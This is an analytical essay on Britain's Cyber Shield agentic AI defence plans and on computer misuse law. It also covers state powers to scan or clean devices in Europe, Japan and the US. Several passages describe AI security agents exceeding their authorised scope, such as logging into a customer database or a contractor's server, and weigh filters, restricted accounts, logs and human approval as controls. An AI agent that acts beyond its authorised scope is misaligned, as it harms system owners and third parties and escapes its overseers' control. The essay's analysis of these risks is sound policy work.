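Old equipment is one obstacle. Michael Adjei of the security firm Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching hold back most of the organisations on which national resilience depends, so their defences will not run at machine speed. In CPO Magazine's *“Cyber Shield,” Britain’s Agentic AI Cyber Defense Project*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs cites the National Audit Office, the public spending auditor, which found that nearly a third of government IT was out of date and that half of the vulnerable systems had no fully funded plan for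 repair. If a gateway is past its end of support, an agent could do little more than switch off its login page, which would leave the engineers unable to reach the pumps.

Owners also do not know what devices they have. Krell points to a government-commissioned study of the routers and switches that connect office networks to industrial ones. Staff routinely leave them unpatched because neither the office team nor the industrial team regards them as its own. The Dutch municipalities had the same trouble with internet-facing machines. A national scan partly answers this objection because it can detect a forgotten device that faces the internet, whereas an agent that an owner installs will probably check only where the owner points it. But a national scan cannot detect a router between the office and the pumps from outside, so the water company would have to find it first.

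Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether the results of a large-scale scanner would "simply disappear into the abyss". This has already happened to findings made without AI. Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for Scotland's Western Isles, suffered a ransomware attack in November 2023. O'Sullivan reports that the Accounts Commission later found the council had not fixed many of the weaknesses the attackers used, although they had come to light in 2021–22.

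The NCSC has made the same point. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* describes guidance in which the head of the agency's vulnerability management group, identified only as Ruth C, warned that finding flaws does not automatically make an organisation safer. It can make things worse if the organisation has no process for ranking and fixing them.

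This is a serious problem for the NCSC's plan, in which agents will find weaknesses first and repair them automatically later. Automatic repair would stop findings from piling up, but it also needs the most research. Until it works, a better scanner will give the water company's technician more to do. In the first phase, the NCSC should therefore pay for people who help owners with repairs, as Wiz did in Scan for Good, and measure success by the number of weaknesses that owners fix.

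I find Michael Jepson's objection less convincing.

 

Jepson, who heads penetration testing at CybaVerse, told Computer Weekly that organisations are mostly breached through weak passwords, poorly enforced login protections and misconfigured systems, and that an AI agent would often not flag these. But agents have found such weaknesses on live networks, including the leaked keys and careless permissions in Scan for Good. Jepson's point about process is stronger, because an agent can change a bad password but cannot stop the contractor from setting the same one on the next gateway.

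The NCSC concedes that the programme "faces significant delivery challenges" and that government cannot build or run it alone. The agency also accepts, in the summary of its *One does not simply defend agentically*, that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers.

### The United States and its allies

The American government's Gold Eagle programme is an AI-powered clearinghouse that gathers reports of vulnerabilities and coordinates the response. Experts consulted by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, considered the government's promises for it overblown, but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch or protect first.

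If AI finds flaws faster than makers and owners can deal with them, the water company's technician will need help working out which ones matter. A clearinghouse could know that a flaw is dangerous without knowing whether the water company uses the affected product or whether its gateway faces the internet. CISA's Cyber Hygiene scans can supply that information for organisations that enrol, but neither the scans nor the clearinghouse installs patches.

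A clearinghouse also doesn't need to send requests to anyone's network, so it avoids most of the questions about permission that Cyber Shield raises. Scan for Good does use AI to test live systems for outside owners, but a private company does the testing with the owners' authorisation.

In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, jointly called for action on AI. New Zealand's NCSC explains in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) that they did so because frontier AI can find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale. The call is about preparing for that risk and does not create a shared scanner.

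### What runs and what is only planned

| Programme | Stage | Step | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC national scan | Running, with conventional tools | Version check | Opt-out |
| GC3 tests on published code | First phase finished | None; the models read public code | Opt-in by departments |
| GC3 tests on unpublished code | Planned | Closest to an internal scan | Opt-in by departments |
| Cyber Shield's red agents | First phase funded | Login check, exploit test and internal scan | Opt-in if each owner controls them; unsettled if they act for the UK |
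| Cyber Shield's blue agents | First phase funded; fully autonomous repair does not exist | Automatic repair | The same |
| NERV Centre | Funded | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Gold Eagle | Announced | None; it coordinates information | None needed from network owners |

The NCSC does not use these categories, so the placement of the red and blue agents is inferred from what they would have to do. If the NCSC keeps to the idea that each owner has control, everything that enters a private network will start as opt-in.

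Participation may not stay voluntary. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University, told SecurityWeek that governments use voluntary pledges to establish norms that regulation later turns into rules. He was talking about the Cyber Resilience Pledge, under which companies promise to join Early Warning, but his reasoning could also apply to AI agents. Once most large water companies had accepted the agents, a regulator might ask why a small one had not.

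## When does a scan break computer misuse law?

If one of Cyber Shield's red agents tried the contractor's standard password on the water company's gateway without permission, whoever ran the agent could be committing a crime, even if they only wanted to warn the company. The main laws are Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Neither law bans scanning itself, and neither has a general exception for people who mean well. Under both, the main question is whether the access was authorised.

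### The British offences

A person commits an offence under section 1 of the 1990 Act if they make a computer perform any function with the intention of gaining access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The attempt does not have to succeed or cause harm, and the person need not have a particular computer in mind. Section 17 defines access broadly, to include copying data, using a program, or having data output from the machine, for example by displaying it on a screen.

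Section 17 defines access as unauthorised when the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is. Permission for one kind of access therefore does not extend to another. The House of Lords applied this strictly in the Allison case of 1999. An American Express employee who was authorised to open only the customer accounts assigned to her had looked at others and passed the details to a fraudster. The Lords held that her permission did not cover those other accounts, although she opened them on the same system.

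Section 3 covers interference. A person commits this offence by doing something to a computer that they know is unauthorised, while intending to impair the computer or being reckless about impairing it. Preventing or hindering access to a program or data also counts, and the effect can be temporary. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Section 3ZA, added in 2015, covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage, including disruption to a supply of water. The maximum is 14 years, or life if the act causes or significantly risks death, illness or injury.

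Section 10 gives some protection to officials who act under another law. It preserves powers of inspection, search and seizure and, since 2015, any other legislation that authorises or requires the conduct. It does not create a power to scan, so an agency without the owner's consent needs that power from another statute. Section 10 also stops owners from making a police search unlawful by posting a notice that bars the police. That rule protects only constables and others whose duty is to investigate offences, and an agency looking for old software is not investigating an offence.

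Running the scanner from abroad does not avoid the Act. A section 1 offence needs a significant link with the UK, which exists if either the person or the target computer is there. The Act therefore applies when the operators of commercial databases such as Shodan and Censys scan British machines from other countries, although British police would find it harder to act against them.

### Reading the login page

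A version check meets the first part of the section 1 offence because the scanner makes the gateway send its login page, which the agency intends to read. The water company never explicitly agreed to this, so the check is lawful only if the company's consent was implied.

The High Court considered implied permission in DPP v Lennon (2006). Lennon, a teenager who had lost his job, used a program to send his former employer an estimated five million emails, most of them made to look as if they came from the human resources manager. A district judge found that he had no case to answer, because a mail server exists to receive mail. The High Court disagreed, holding that anyone who runs a mail server accepts ordinary emails but not a flood sent to disrupt the server. One judge said that if Lennon had asked to send the manager an email about his dismissal, she would have wondered why he bothered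 to ask, but she would have given a different answer if he had asked to send the flood.

The same test is useful for scans. A company that puts a login page on the internet expects strangers' browsers to request it. The NCSC says its scanner interacts with a system in much the same way as a browser, and that reading a version number that software publicly advertises complies with the Act. That seems right. The Act's knowledge requirement also protects the agency's staff, because people who honestly believe the owner has implicitly agreed do not know that their access is unauthorised.

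The argument has limits because a court might also consider why an agency reads the page. Lennon's purpose helped to put his emails outside the implied permission. Owners who would welcome a warning might object to a permanent national record of their weak points. But a search engine also stores pages from strangers' servers, and few owners regard that as an intrusion.

An owner's objection is a more serious problem. If the water company emails the NCSC to opt out, the agency can no longer infer that the company agrees, so its legal argument depends on honouring opt-outs. Once the relevant staff knew of the objection, any scan of the gateway would be hard to defend, even if the agency was still processing the request.

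### Beyond the login page

Even the safe test messages that many ordinary scanners send carry a legal risk, as R v Cuthbert (2005) shows. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated £30 to an appeal for victims of the 2004 tsunami, then suspected that the website was a fake set up to collect card details. To check, he added some dots and slashes to the web address, a well-known way to reach folders outside the public part of a site on a badly configured server. The request failed but set off an alarm. A magistrates' court convicted him under section 1 and fined him £400, though the judge expressed considerable regret.

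Cuthbert took nothing, damaged nothing and was trying to protect himself. He could still be convicted because section 1 depends on intention and knowledge and has no exception for good motives. A magistrates' court sets no precedent, and a higher court might have decided differently. But his request closely resembled those many scanners send, so an agency that wants to stay clearly within the law should send only requests that an ordinary browser or mail program would make.

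A login check without consent is much more clearly an offence. The password prompt shows that the owner has limited access to people with an account, and a factory password printed in a public manual doesn't change that. The offence requires only an intention to gain access, so trying a wrong password is enough to commit it.

An agency can't assume that owners who have never heard of it would let it guess their passwords if it asked, because even volunteers have hesitated over commercial scans. *Active Cyber Defence 2.0* (2025) describes how the NCSC arranged free trials of ten commercial products that scan an organisation from outside. Twenty-seven organisations volunteered, but several still worried about the scanning, and some needed approval from their security staff or from the boards that control changes to their systems. The NCSC found it easier to get suppliers to offer free trials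 than to get organisations to begin them. These concerns were more common in larger organisations, so a small water company might have agreed at once.

An exploit test without consent also breaks section 1, because it bypasses the login page. It may break section 3 too if the agency is reckless. In English criminal law, people are reckless if they know of a risk and it is unreasonable for them to take it. An agency that tests devices unannounced, knowing that old ones sometimes crash under testing, is aware of the risk. It would have to argue that the benefit of finding the flaw made the risk reasonable, which would be difficult if it could have asked the company to choose a safe hour.

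Automatic repair without consent would usually break both sections. Installing a patch alters a program, which is a form of access under section 17. Switching off the gateway's login page is a deliberate act to prevent access, and doing it to keep criminals out is no defence. Even a useful patch may require a restart that prevents access for a few minutes, and section 3 covers temporary effects. If the repair cut engineers off from the pumps and the water supply failed, section 3ZA could apply.

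The owner's consent removes all these problems if the right person gives it. Under section 17, consent to an act must come from somebody who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done. If the contractor owns the gateway, the water company may not be that person. The ownership disputes in the Dutch municipalities suggest that such mistakes would be common. An agency that honestly relied on the wrong signature would not know that its access was unauthorised, so it would not commit the offence. The agency loses that protection once somebody tells it about the mistake.

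Silence is not consent under section 17, and implied permission probably covers only version checks. In Britain, therefore, opt-out scanning is lawful for version checks, but opt-out login checks, exploit tests, internal scans and repairs would need a statute to authorise them.

### The promised defence for researchers

Campaigners have sought reform of the Act since January 2020, according to Computer Weekly. Their main demand is a statutory defence that would let courts acquit people who find and report weaknesses in good faith. The CyberUp Campaign, an industry group that leads the effort, reported that 71% of the threat researchers it surveyed in 2023 worried about breaking the Act by accident, in evidence the UK Parliament published in January 2026.

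Ministers have accepted the principle of a legal defence for researchers. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025) reports that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised one on 3 December 2025 for those who meet certain safeguards. Members of both Houses had already been trying for some time to add a defence to other bills. The CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* lists attempts on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, the Crime and Policing Bill and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The sponsors withdrew them at committee stage, in the last case after the minister gave assurances about the government's plans. Peers returned to the subject in March 2026, and Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records that the Conservative spokesman agreed the Act needed updating.

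The King's Speech in May 2026 placed the reform in a National Security Bill. The reform does not appear to be in the short bill on state threats that MPs debated in June, because in July the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described the reforming bill as forthcoming. The official text of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, updated to 10 September 2026, contains no defence for researchers.

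The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is further ahead, and MPs considered the Lords' amendments to it on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). But it would not provide a defence quickly. An amendment in the House of Lords' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) papers would only have required ministers to review, within 12 months, whether a defence to section 1 was necessary or desirable. The review would not have had to cover section 3, which matters most for exploit tests and repairs.

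The government's proposed defence is narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing people briefed on the proposals in May, reports that it would cover only scans of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, so they could not check whether it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council could use the defence. About 300 people, or 0.4% of the sector's workforce, have that accreditation.

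Accredited researchers would also have to carry out the tests themselves and could not direct others to do so. The proposals did not address AI agents, and the rules, as The Record describes them, would fit an agent badly. An agent does the testing in place of the researcher, and it is most useful after the point where a researcher would have to stop, because it can work out whether a suspected flaw is real. People briefed on the proposals thought that requiring researchers to do their own testing would cause difficulties even for senior staff who oversee automated tools, though defendants could argue that an agent is only a tool, like a conventional scanner that a researcher starts with one command.

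The government's own scanning may be one reason for the reform. The sources told The Record that the government had acknowledged in meetings that the Act was constraining the NCSC as well as the police. The NCSC replied that its activities comply with the law and are governed by a robust framework. Both statements can be true, since an agency can comply by limiting itself to version checks and still want to do more. A defence that required staff to stop on finding a flaw would not let the agency do much more.

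CyberUp's own wording would go much further. It would redefine unauthorised access to exclude cases where the person reasonably believed that the owner would have agreed. This is close to the question the judge asked in Lennon, and it would have given Cuthbert an arguable defence. A state agency could also argue that most owners would welcome a test of their factory passwords, though the volunteers' hesitation in the NCSC's trials would be evidence against that claim.

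### The American statute

The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorised access, and thereby obtain information. It covers almost any machine connected to the internet. The Act also contains offences for causing damage, which means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. A person who deliberately gains access without authorisation can be guilty of one of these offences even if the damage was accidental.

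The Supreme Court narrowed the access offence in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded authorised access, because the record was in a part of the system open to him. His corrupt purpose did not matter. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, in which a person either may enter a particular part of a computer or may not. It left open whether a gate must be technical, such as a password, or can also be a term in a contract or policy.

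In hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (2022), a federal appeals court applied this approach to public websites. hiQ collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn demanded in writing that it stop. The court thought that reading pages open to anyone without a password probably does not count as access without authorisation, because those pages have no gate. The ruling came at a preliminary stage and binds only federal courts in the western states, and hiQ later lost for breaching LinkedIn's user agreement. But on the court's reasoning, an American agency could probably keep reading a gateway's version number even after the owner objected. In Britain, an objection would probably end the permission.

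Looking for open ports has had some legal protection for longer. In Moulton v. VC3 (2000), a contractor who maintained a Georgia county's emergency call system had scanned the ports of a connected network that VC3 looked after. A federal court found that the scan had not damaged the network and that the time VC3 spent investigating it did not count as damage. The decision came from a single trial court and was based on the lack of damage, not on whether the scan was authorised. A year later Congress added a definition of "loss" to the CFAA that includes the cost of responding to an offence, so the case now offers less protection to anyone whose scan is an offence.

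A password prompt clearly restricts access, so guessing the password would be an offence if it let the scanner obtain information, and could be an attempted offence if it did not. The same applies to an exploit test that gets past the prompt.

The CFAA's counterpart to section 10 is section 1030(f), under which the Act does not prohibit "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by a law enforcement agency or a US intelligence agency. "Protective" seems to describe a scan well, but the exception covers only those agencies. The FBI qualifies. CISA is a civilian agency whose job is to help owners protect themselves, and it is doubtful that a court would consider it a law enforcement or intelligence agency. Something else must also lawfully authorise the activity, so the exception, like section 10, does not itself grant a power to scan. For private owners, CISA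 avoids the problem by relying on the signed letter that authorises Cyber Hygiene scans.

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, who try to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owners does not qualify. The policy guides federal prosecutors' decisions but does not create a legal defence, bind state prosecutors or prevent an owner from suing. It still gives researchers more assurance than the British equivalent. The Record describes a company that worked with the police and told a senior officer that it had accessed a criminal's network. The officer replied that it need not worry, since prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers pointed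 out that no firm could get insurance on that basis.

| Step, without consent or a statutory power | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Version check | Probably lawful until the owner objects | Probably lawful, perhaps even after the owner objects |
| Login check | Section 1 offence, even if the guess fails | Offence if the scanner gets in and obtains information; possibly an attempt if it does not |
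| Exploit test | Section 1 offence, and section 3 if the tester was reckless about a crash | Access offence, and a damage offence if the device fails |
| Internal scan | Section 1 offence | Access offence |
| Automatic repair | Section 1 offence and usually section 3 | Access offence, and a damage offence if the repair puts a system out of action |

### Permission for an agent that chooses its own acts

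A network's owner usually agrees to a test by signing a document that lists the machines and the permitted techniques. This works for a conventional scanner, but nobody can list in advance what an AI agent will do.

Suppose the water company agrees to an internal scan of its office computers. The agent finds a file with the customer database password and logs in to prove it works. The company agreed to let the agent look for weaknesses, and a leaked password is one, but under the reasoning in Allison, permission for the office computers would not cover the database. Reading customers' records is a different kind of access from checking office computers for missing patches.

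The company could sign a broader document allowing any test on any of its machines. That would probably be valid, but a technician who has never seen an agent at work may not realise what the company is accepting. It would also not cover other people's machines, so if the agent found the contractor's own server through the gateway and logged in, only the contractor could have given permission.

Scope is already uncertain without AI. In the NCSC's trials, every product automatically treated all subdomains of a customer's web domain as in scope. If the water company's bill-payment page is a subdomain that runs on a billing firm's server, a scan the water company ordered would reach the billing firm. The NCSC also found that suppliers described their scanning in many loosely defined terms, so two people could sign the same form and expect different tests. The more intrusive checks usually had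 to be switched on separately, a useful protection that might be missing with an AI agent free to choose its methods.

Technical limits on scope are the strongest remedy. An operator can put the agent behind a filter that allows connections only to listed addresses, so the agent can't reach the contractor's server whatever it tries. The filter doesn't control what the agent does on a machine it may reach, however, and the customer database could be on the same server as an office application. The operator can therefore give the agent an account that can't open the database, and can remove tools that change settings. But account restrictions won't reliably hold an agent whose purpose is to find out whether an intruder could get past them.

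A complete log of commands lets the company see what happened, undo a change and settle a dispute about who did what. It can't make an unauthorised act lawful afterwards, because both statutes require permission at the time of the act.

Human approval comes closest to solving the legal problem, because a person decides on each act before it happens. But that person needs authority from the owner, and an employee of the scanning agency has only the authority the owner gave the agency. The approver must also understand each command, and a tired approver will start to accept everything after hundreds of commands in a night.

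An operator could instead require approval only when the kind of access changes: before the agent first tries to log in, before it uses a flaw, before it opens personal data and before it alters anything. The Act would treat what the agent does after each of these points differently from what it did before. The company would receive perhaps a handful of requests during a test, and its technician would know enough to answer most of them. The agent might fail to recognise that it had reached one of these points, so the filter and the restricted account would still be necessary.

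### Whose intention counts?

An AI agent is not a person and cannot commit either offence, so a court would look at the people who built, started or supervised it. The 1990 Act fairly easily covers those who wanted the result, because section 1 applies to anybody who causes a computer to perform a function, and under section 3 doing an act includes causing it to be done. An official who tells an agent to get into the gateway by any means is in the same legal position as one who types the commands.

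The harder case is an agent that goes beyond its instructions. If the operator limited it to the office computers and reasonably expected it to stay there, the operator did not intend to access the database and did not know that the access was unauthorised. Section 1 requires both. Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing the computer, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. An operator whose agent unexpectedly restarted the gateway would probably lack that knowledge, however careless the instructions were.

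The position changes when the operator expects the agent to overstep. Section 1 does not require an intention to access any particular computer or data, so a person who releases an agent to break into whatever it can find is not excused by being unable to name the targets. English courts can also treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. Logs can therefore hurt the operator as well as help. If they show that an agent logged into the wrong systems on Monday, and the operator runs it again on Tuesday with the same instructions, the operator will find it much harder to claim that the second intrusion was a surprise.

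The result would be similar under American law, for slightly different reasons. The CFAA requires access to be intentional, so an operator who had taken care to confine the agent could argue that the entry was unintentional. But if a court found the entry intentional, the operator could be guilty of causing damage that nobody intended.

Section 3A makes it a separate British offence to supply a program, such as the agent, while believing that it is likely to be used to commit a computer misuse offence. A firm that gave the NCSC a red agent for authorised tests would have no such belief, but a firm might if it sold the same agent to anyone who paid after learning that customers used it to break into other people's systems.

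So an agent can sometimes enter a system without permission and damage it without anyone being guilty of an offence. If it stopped the water company's pumps, the company might have no crime to report and only a possible claim for compensation.

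## Can the state scan without the owner's permission?

A state agency can scan without permission where a statute allows it, and several legislatures have passed such statutes. Most of them let an agency read what a system exposes to the internet. Japan also lets a public institute try passwords. American judges have let the FBI delete files from private machines, and Germany has just approved similar powers for its federal police. None of these laws clearly lets an agency patch a machine that is vulnerable but not yet infected.

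### Reading public systems in Europe

The European Union's main cybersecurity law is the NIS2 directive, which each member state has to write into its own law. Article 11 lets national incident response teams carry out "proactive non-intrusive scanning" of the publicly accessible systems of "essential and important entities" (European Union, 2022). These are mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health. The teams must use the scans to find vulnerable or badly configured systems and inform the organisations concerned. They do not need the owner's request or consent.

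Deeper scanning requires a request from the organisation. The University of Luxembourg's *CSIRTs tasks under NIS 1 and NIS 2* (2023) compares the two directives and shows that the CSIRTs' duty to scan an organisation's systems at its request is new in NIS 2. The recitals in the European Union's *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* add that CSIRTs should be able to monitor an organisation's internet-facing equipment on request, including equipment kept off its premises.

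Article 11 does not define "non-intrusive". Reading a version number surely qualifies, and guessing a password probably does not. The article also forbids any negative effect on the functioning of a service, so a harmless-looking test message that crashed an old gateway would break the rule, however careful the team had been. A water company with one technician may be too small for the directive to cover.

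Until 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) could scan only federal bodies, critical infrastructure and a few kinds of large company. In a statement to a parliamentary committee, *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung des Innenausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages am 13.10.2025* (2025), the BSI asked for the power to scan every IP address in Germany. It argued that most European states already allowed this and that attackers regularly scan the whole address space anyway.

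A month later parliament largely agreed. Section 15 of the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025) lets the BSI send queries to publicly reachable systems to find known vulnerabilities and other risks. It does not restrict the scans to particular kinds of organisation, but they must serve one of the BSI's statutory tasks. It requires neither a court order nor the owner's consent, and it does not mention opting out.

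In return, the BSI has legal duties that the NCSC does not have for its opt-out scan. It must tell the person responsible for a vulnerable system about the problem without delay, and should point out how to fix it. If finding that person would take disproportionate effort, it must normally tell the network's operator instead. It must delete any information protected by the constitutional secrecy of telecommunications unless narrow conditions allow it to pass the information on. The same law makes operators of critical installations, including water companies above a certain size, register their public IP address ranges and a contact whom the BSI can reach at any time.

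### Japan's password checks

In 2018 Japan amended the law governing NICT, a national research institute for communications technology, so that it could log in to strangers' devices. Japanese law otherwise prohibits entering someone else's password without permission. The institute launched a project called NOTICE in February 2019. It looks for cameras, routers and similar devices with weak passwords, which malware such as Mirai can easily take over.

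NICT tries a list of common usernames and passwords on devices at Japanese IP addresses. If one works, it gives the address and related details to the internet provider, which warns the customer. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *IoT機器調査及び利用者への注意喚起（NOTICE）*, an official summary from 2020, gives "admin1234", "supervisor" and "11111111" as examples of the passwords. NICT had to write a plan and get the minister's approval before starting. By August 2020, 62 providers had joined, and NICT was checking about 110 million addresses once a month.

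The institute's planned list of about a hundred passwords later grew to several hundred username and password pairs. *パスワード設定不備の IoT 機器における悪用リスクの実態解明* (2024), a NICT paper on devices with poorly chosen passwords, reports that the monthly surveys found 10,000 or more vulnerable devices at their peak, or roughly one for every 11,000 addresses scanned. These devices were still worth finding early, because most were probably not yet infected with Mirai, which shuts down a device's remote-login service after infecting it and would have stopped the device from accepting NICT's password.

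An opt-in service in the same country reached far fewer devices. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a website, run by university researchers, that scans a visitor's home devices on request. The site had 114,747 users between February 2022 and May 2024, but only 417 of them had to be warned. Owners who ask for a scan may also be more careful than those who never would.

The public was told about NOTICE, but nobody told owners in advance whether NICT would test their own devices. Infosec Institute's *Japan's IoT scanning project looks for vulnerable IoT devices* describes plans to publicize the project with posters on public transport and in appliance shops. NICT promised not to intrude into the devices or collect more information than the survey needed.

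The law set the password checks to end in March 2024, but they have continued, and the project has grown. *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* (Takashima, 2026), a presentation by an NICT staff member, reports that since April 2024 the institute's formal duties have also included looking for outdated built-in software, infected devices and devices that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. By December 2025, 96 providers were taking part.

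Even when the state has permission to scan, people may not act on its warnings. NICT put volunteers in a mock living room with a phone and a computer and gave them emails to read, including one of the project's warnings. Only 5% named the warning as an email that had caught their attention. About half had not noticed it at all. Most of the rest had taken it for spam or thought it had nothing to do with them. Even after reading it, 83% found it suspicious.

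Some of the largest improvements came from companies. One router model, built into the walls of apartments, appeared about 17,000 times in the survey. The provider that had installed it then blocked access to it from the internet, and the count fell to about 1,700 without residents having to do anything. The survey also gave the ministry evidence for stricter rules on new devices, because some certified models let buyers postpone changing the factory password.

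Takashima describes a newer service in which NICT uses its password-checking skills to test government bodies. Each body submits a list of its addresses and agrees to the tests. Japan therefore asks its ministries for permission but does not ask households.

### Deleting what an intruder left behind

In early 2021 attackers broke into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells on them, small scripts that let an intruder control a server through an ordinary web connection. Many owners removed the shells after public warnings, but hundreds remained. In April a federal judge in Texas gave the FBI a warrant to remove them.

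The agents connected to each of the intruders' shells with its password, copied it as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete only that file. They did not install Microsoft's patch or look for other malware, so any server that was vulnerable before the operation stayed vulnerable. The FBI told the owners only afterwards. It used an official FBI address to email those whose contact details were public, and asked internet providers to pass the message to the others.

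A second operation targeted PlugX, a program that Chinese state-backed hackers used to steal files. The French security company Sekoia had taken over an internet address from which infected machines collected their instructions. Sekoia and the French police found that they could reply with PlugX's built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it did not affect anything else, and obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. The Justice Department then announced that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers. Internet providers told the owners.

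In 2024 the FBI also changed the firewall settings on hundreds of small routers that Russian military hackers had taken over. After deleting the hackers' files, it set the firewalls to block remote management. This was closer to a repair than deleting files is, because it blocked the route the hackers had used. Owners could undo the firewall change by resetting their routers to factory settings.

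The FBI has moved away from asking owners for consent. In the 2011 operation against the Coreflood malware, the government asked identified owners to sign a consent form before it deleted the program from their machines. In a 2021 operation, it deleted malware first and told the owners afterwards.

The legal basis is Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Since 2016 it has let one judge approve remote searches of computers across the country if hackers have damaged them without authorisation and they are in at least five judicial districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to give each owner a copy of the warrant. A gateway that merely runs old software does not meet the damage condition, which limits the rule's use for scanning.

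German law has similar limits, but gives judges a smaller role. Under section 16 of the 2025 law, the BSI can send infected machines a command that removes a named piece of malware. It must first consult the telecommunications regulator and get the data protection commissioner's agreement. Previously, only internet providers could send such commands. The BSI told parliament that this worked badly because providers had usually already redirected the infected machines' traffic to the BSI for analysis and could not reach the machines during the redirection.

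Germany's federal police are getting wider powers. The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a bill introduced in June, let them read, delete or alter attack-related data on the machine the danger comes from, without the owner's knowledge. It also let them forbid an owner to run such a machine. The police must undo their changes afterwards where they can. *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026) reports that the Bundestag adopted the bill in November, and dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) reports that the upper house approved it a week later.

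In the June text, the police needed a court order only to collect data from "private" systems. The bill defined these as systems that a person uses privately and that could reveal a large part of that person's life. A family's laptop would qualify, but the water company's gateway probably would not, so the police could alter it without asking a judge. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, argued that the court-order requirement should cover all systems and that the police should have no access to the data of uninvolved people. The bill allowed measures that unavoidably affect third parties.

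Japan's active cyber defence law of 2025 concerns attackers more than network owners. The government may use communications data when it suspects attack traffic and cannot easily detect the attack another way, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan’s Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* says the government will analyse addresses and traffic patterns, not the content of messages, and authorities will be able to disable foreign servers used for attacks. An independent commission will oversee this. In *Japan’s New Active Cyber Defense Law*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expected the power to disable servers to be ready within a year and a half. The Communist Party objected that the law violates the constitutional secrecy of communications, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Cyber defense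 bill becomes law, allowing gov’t to collect information without consent* (2025).

| Power | Which machines | What the state can do without the owner's consent | Who must agree first |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 11 | Public systems of essential and important entities | Non-intrusive scan | Left to national law |
| Germany, BSI scanning | Publicly reachable systems | Query public interfaces | Nobody |
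| Japan, NOTICE | Devices at Japanese addresses | Try weak passwords | The minister approves the plan |
| Germany, BSI clean-up | Infected systems | Send a command that removes named malware | The data protection commissioner |
| United States, Rule 41 warrant | Machines that hackers have already damaged | Copy and delete malware, and sometimes change a setting | A judge |
| Germany, federal police (June 2026 text) | Machines that an attack comes from | Read, delete or alter data connected with the attack | A judge, for private systems only |
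| Japan, 2025 law | Servers used for attacks | Enter and disable them | An independent commission approves or reviews the action |

Britain has no equivalent to the clean-up powers. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets agencies interfere with equipment under a warrant, but only to obtain information, not to repair the machine.

### Who can say yes?

An agency will ask most owners it can reach for consent, but the person who answers may not have the right to give it. A contractor who keeps the gateway's password, for example, can let a scanner in but may not be entitled to. American courts have considered the same problem with buildings. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room, although the clerk had a key. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), it accepted consent from a person who shared a bedroom with the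 suspect, because they both used it. By this reasoning, a contractor who only maintains the gateway is like the clerk, while one who also runs its own business through the gateway is more like the person sharing the bedroom.

With cloud hosting, the authority to permit a scan is split between the company and its host. If the water company rents a server in a data centre, it can agree to tests of the programs and settings it controls, but only the host can agree to tests of the machinery underneath. If the company instead rents an account on a billing service, it controls almost nothing except its own users and passwords. An exploit test of that service could expose the records of other customers, who have not agreed to it. The agency would need the billing firm's agreement, and many hosts' contracts forbid unapproved tests.

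A parent company's permission may also not be enough. If a group owns five water companies and runs one network for all of them, its security team probably has the authority to approve a scan. If each company runs its own network, the decision belongs to that company's directors, even though the parent can replace them. The agency should ask for written permission from the company that runs the system.

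Even when the right person gives permission, it covers only the owner's rights. A water company, for example, can let a scanner into its office computers, but it cannot waive the privacy of employees whose emails are there or of customers whose bank details are in the billing database. Under European data protection law, the agency needs its own legal basis for handling those people's data, which for a public body usually means a task set out in law. NIS2 also requires scans on request to follow the data protection rules.

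Asking every customer for permission would be impractical, so the better protection is to keep the scanner from reading their records. Before a test, the water company could add an invented customer to the database. An AI agent that finds a way in would prove it by reading only that entry.

### Is the answer free?

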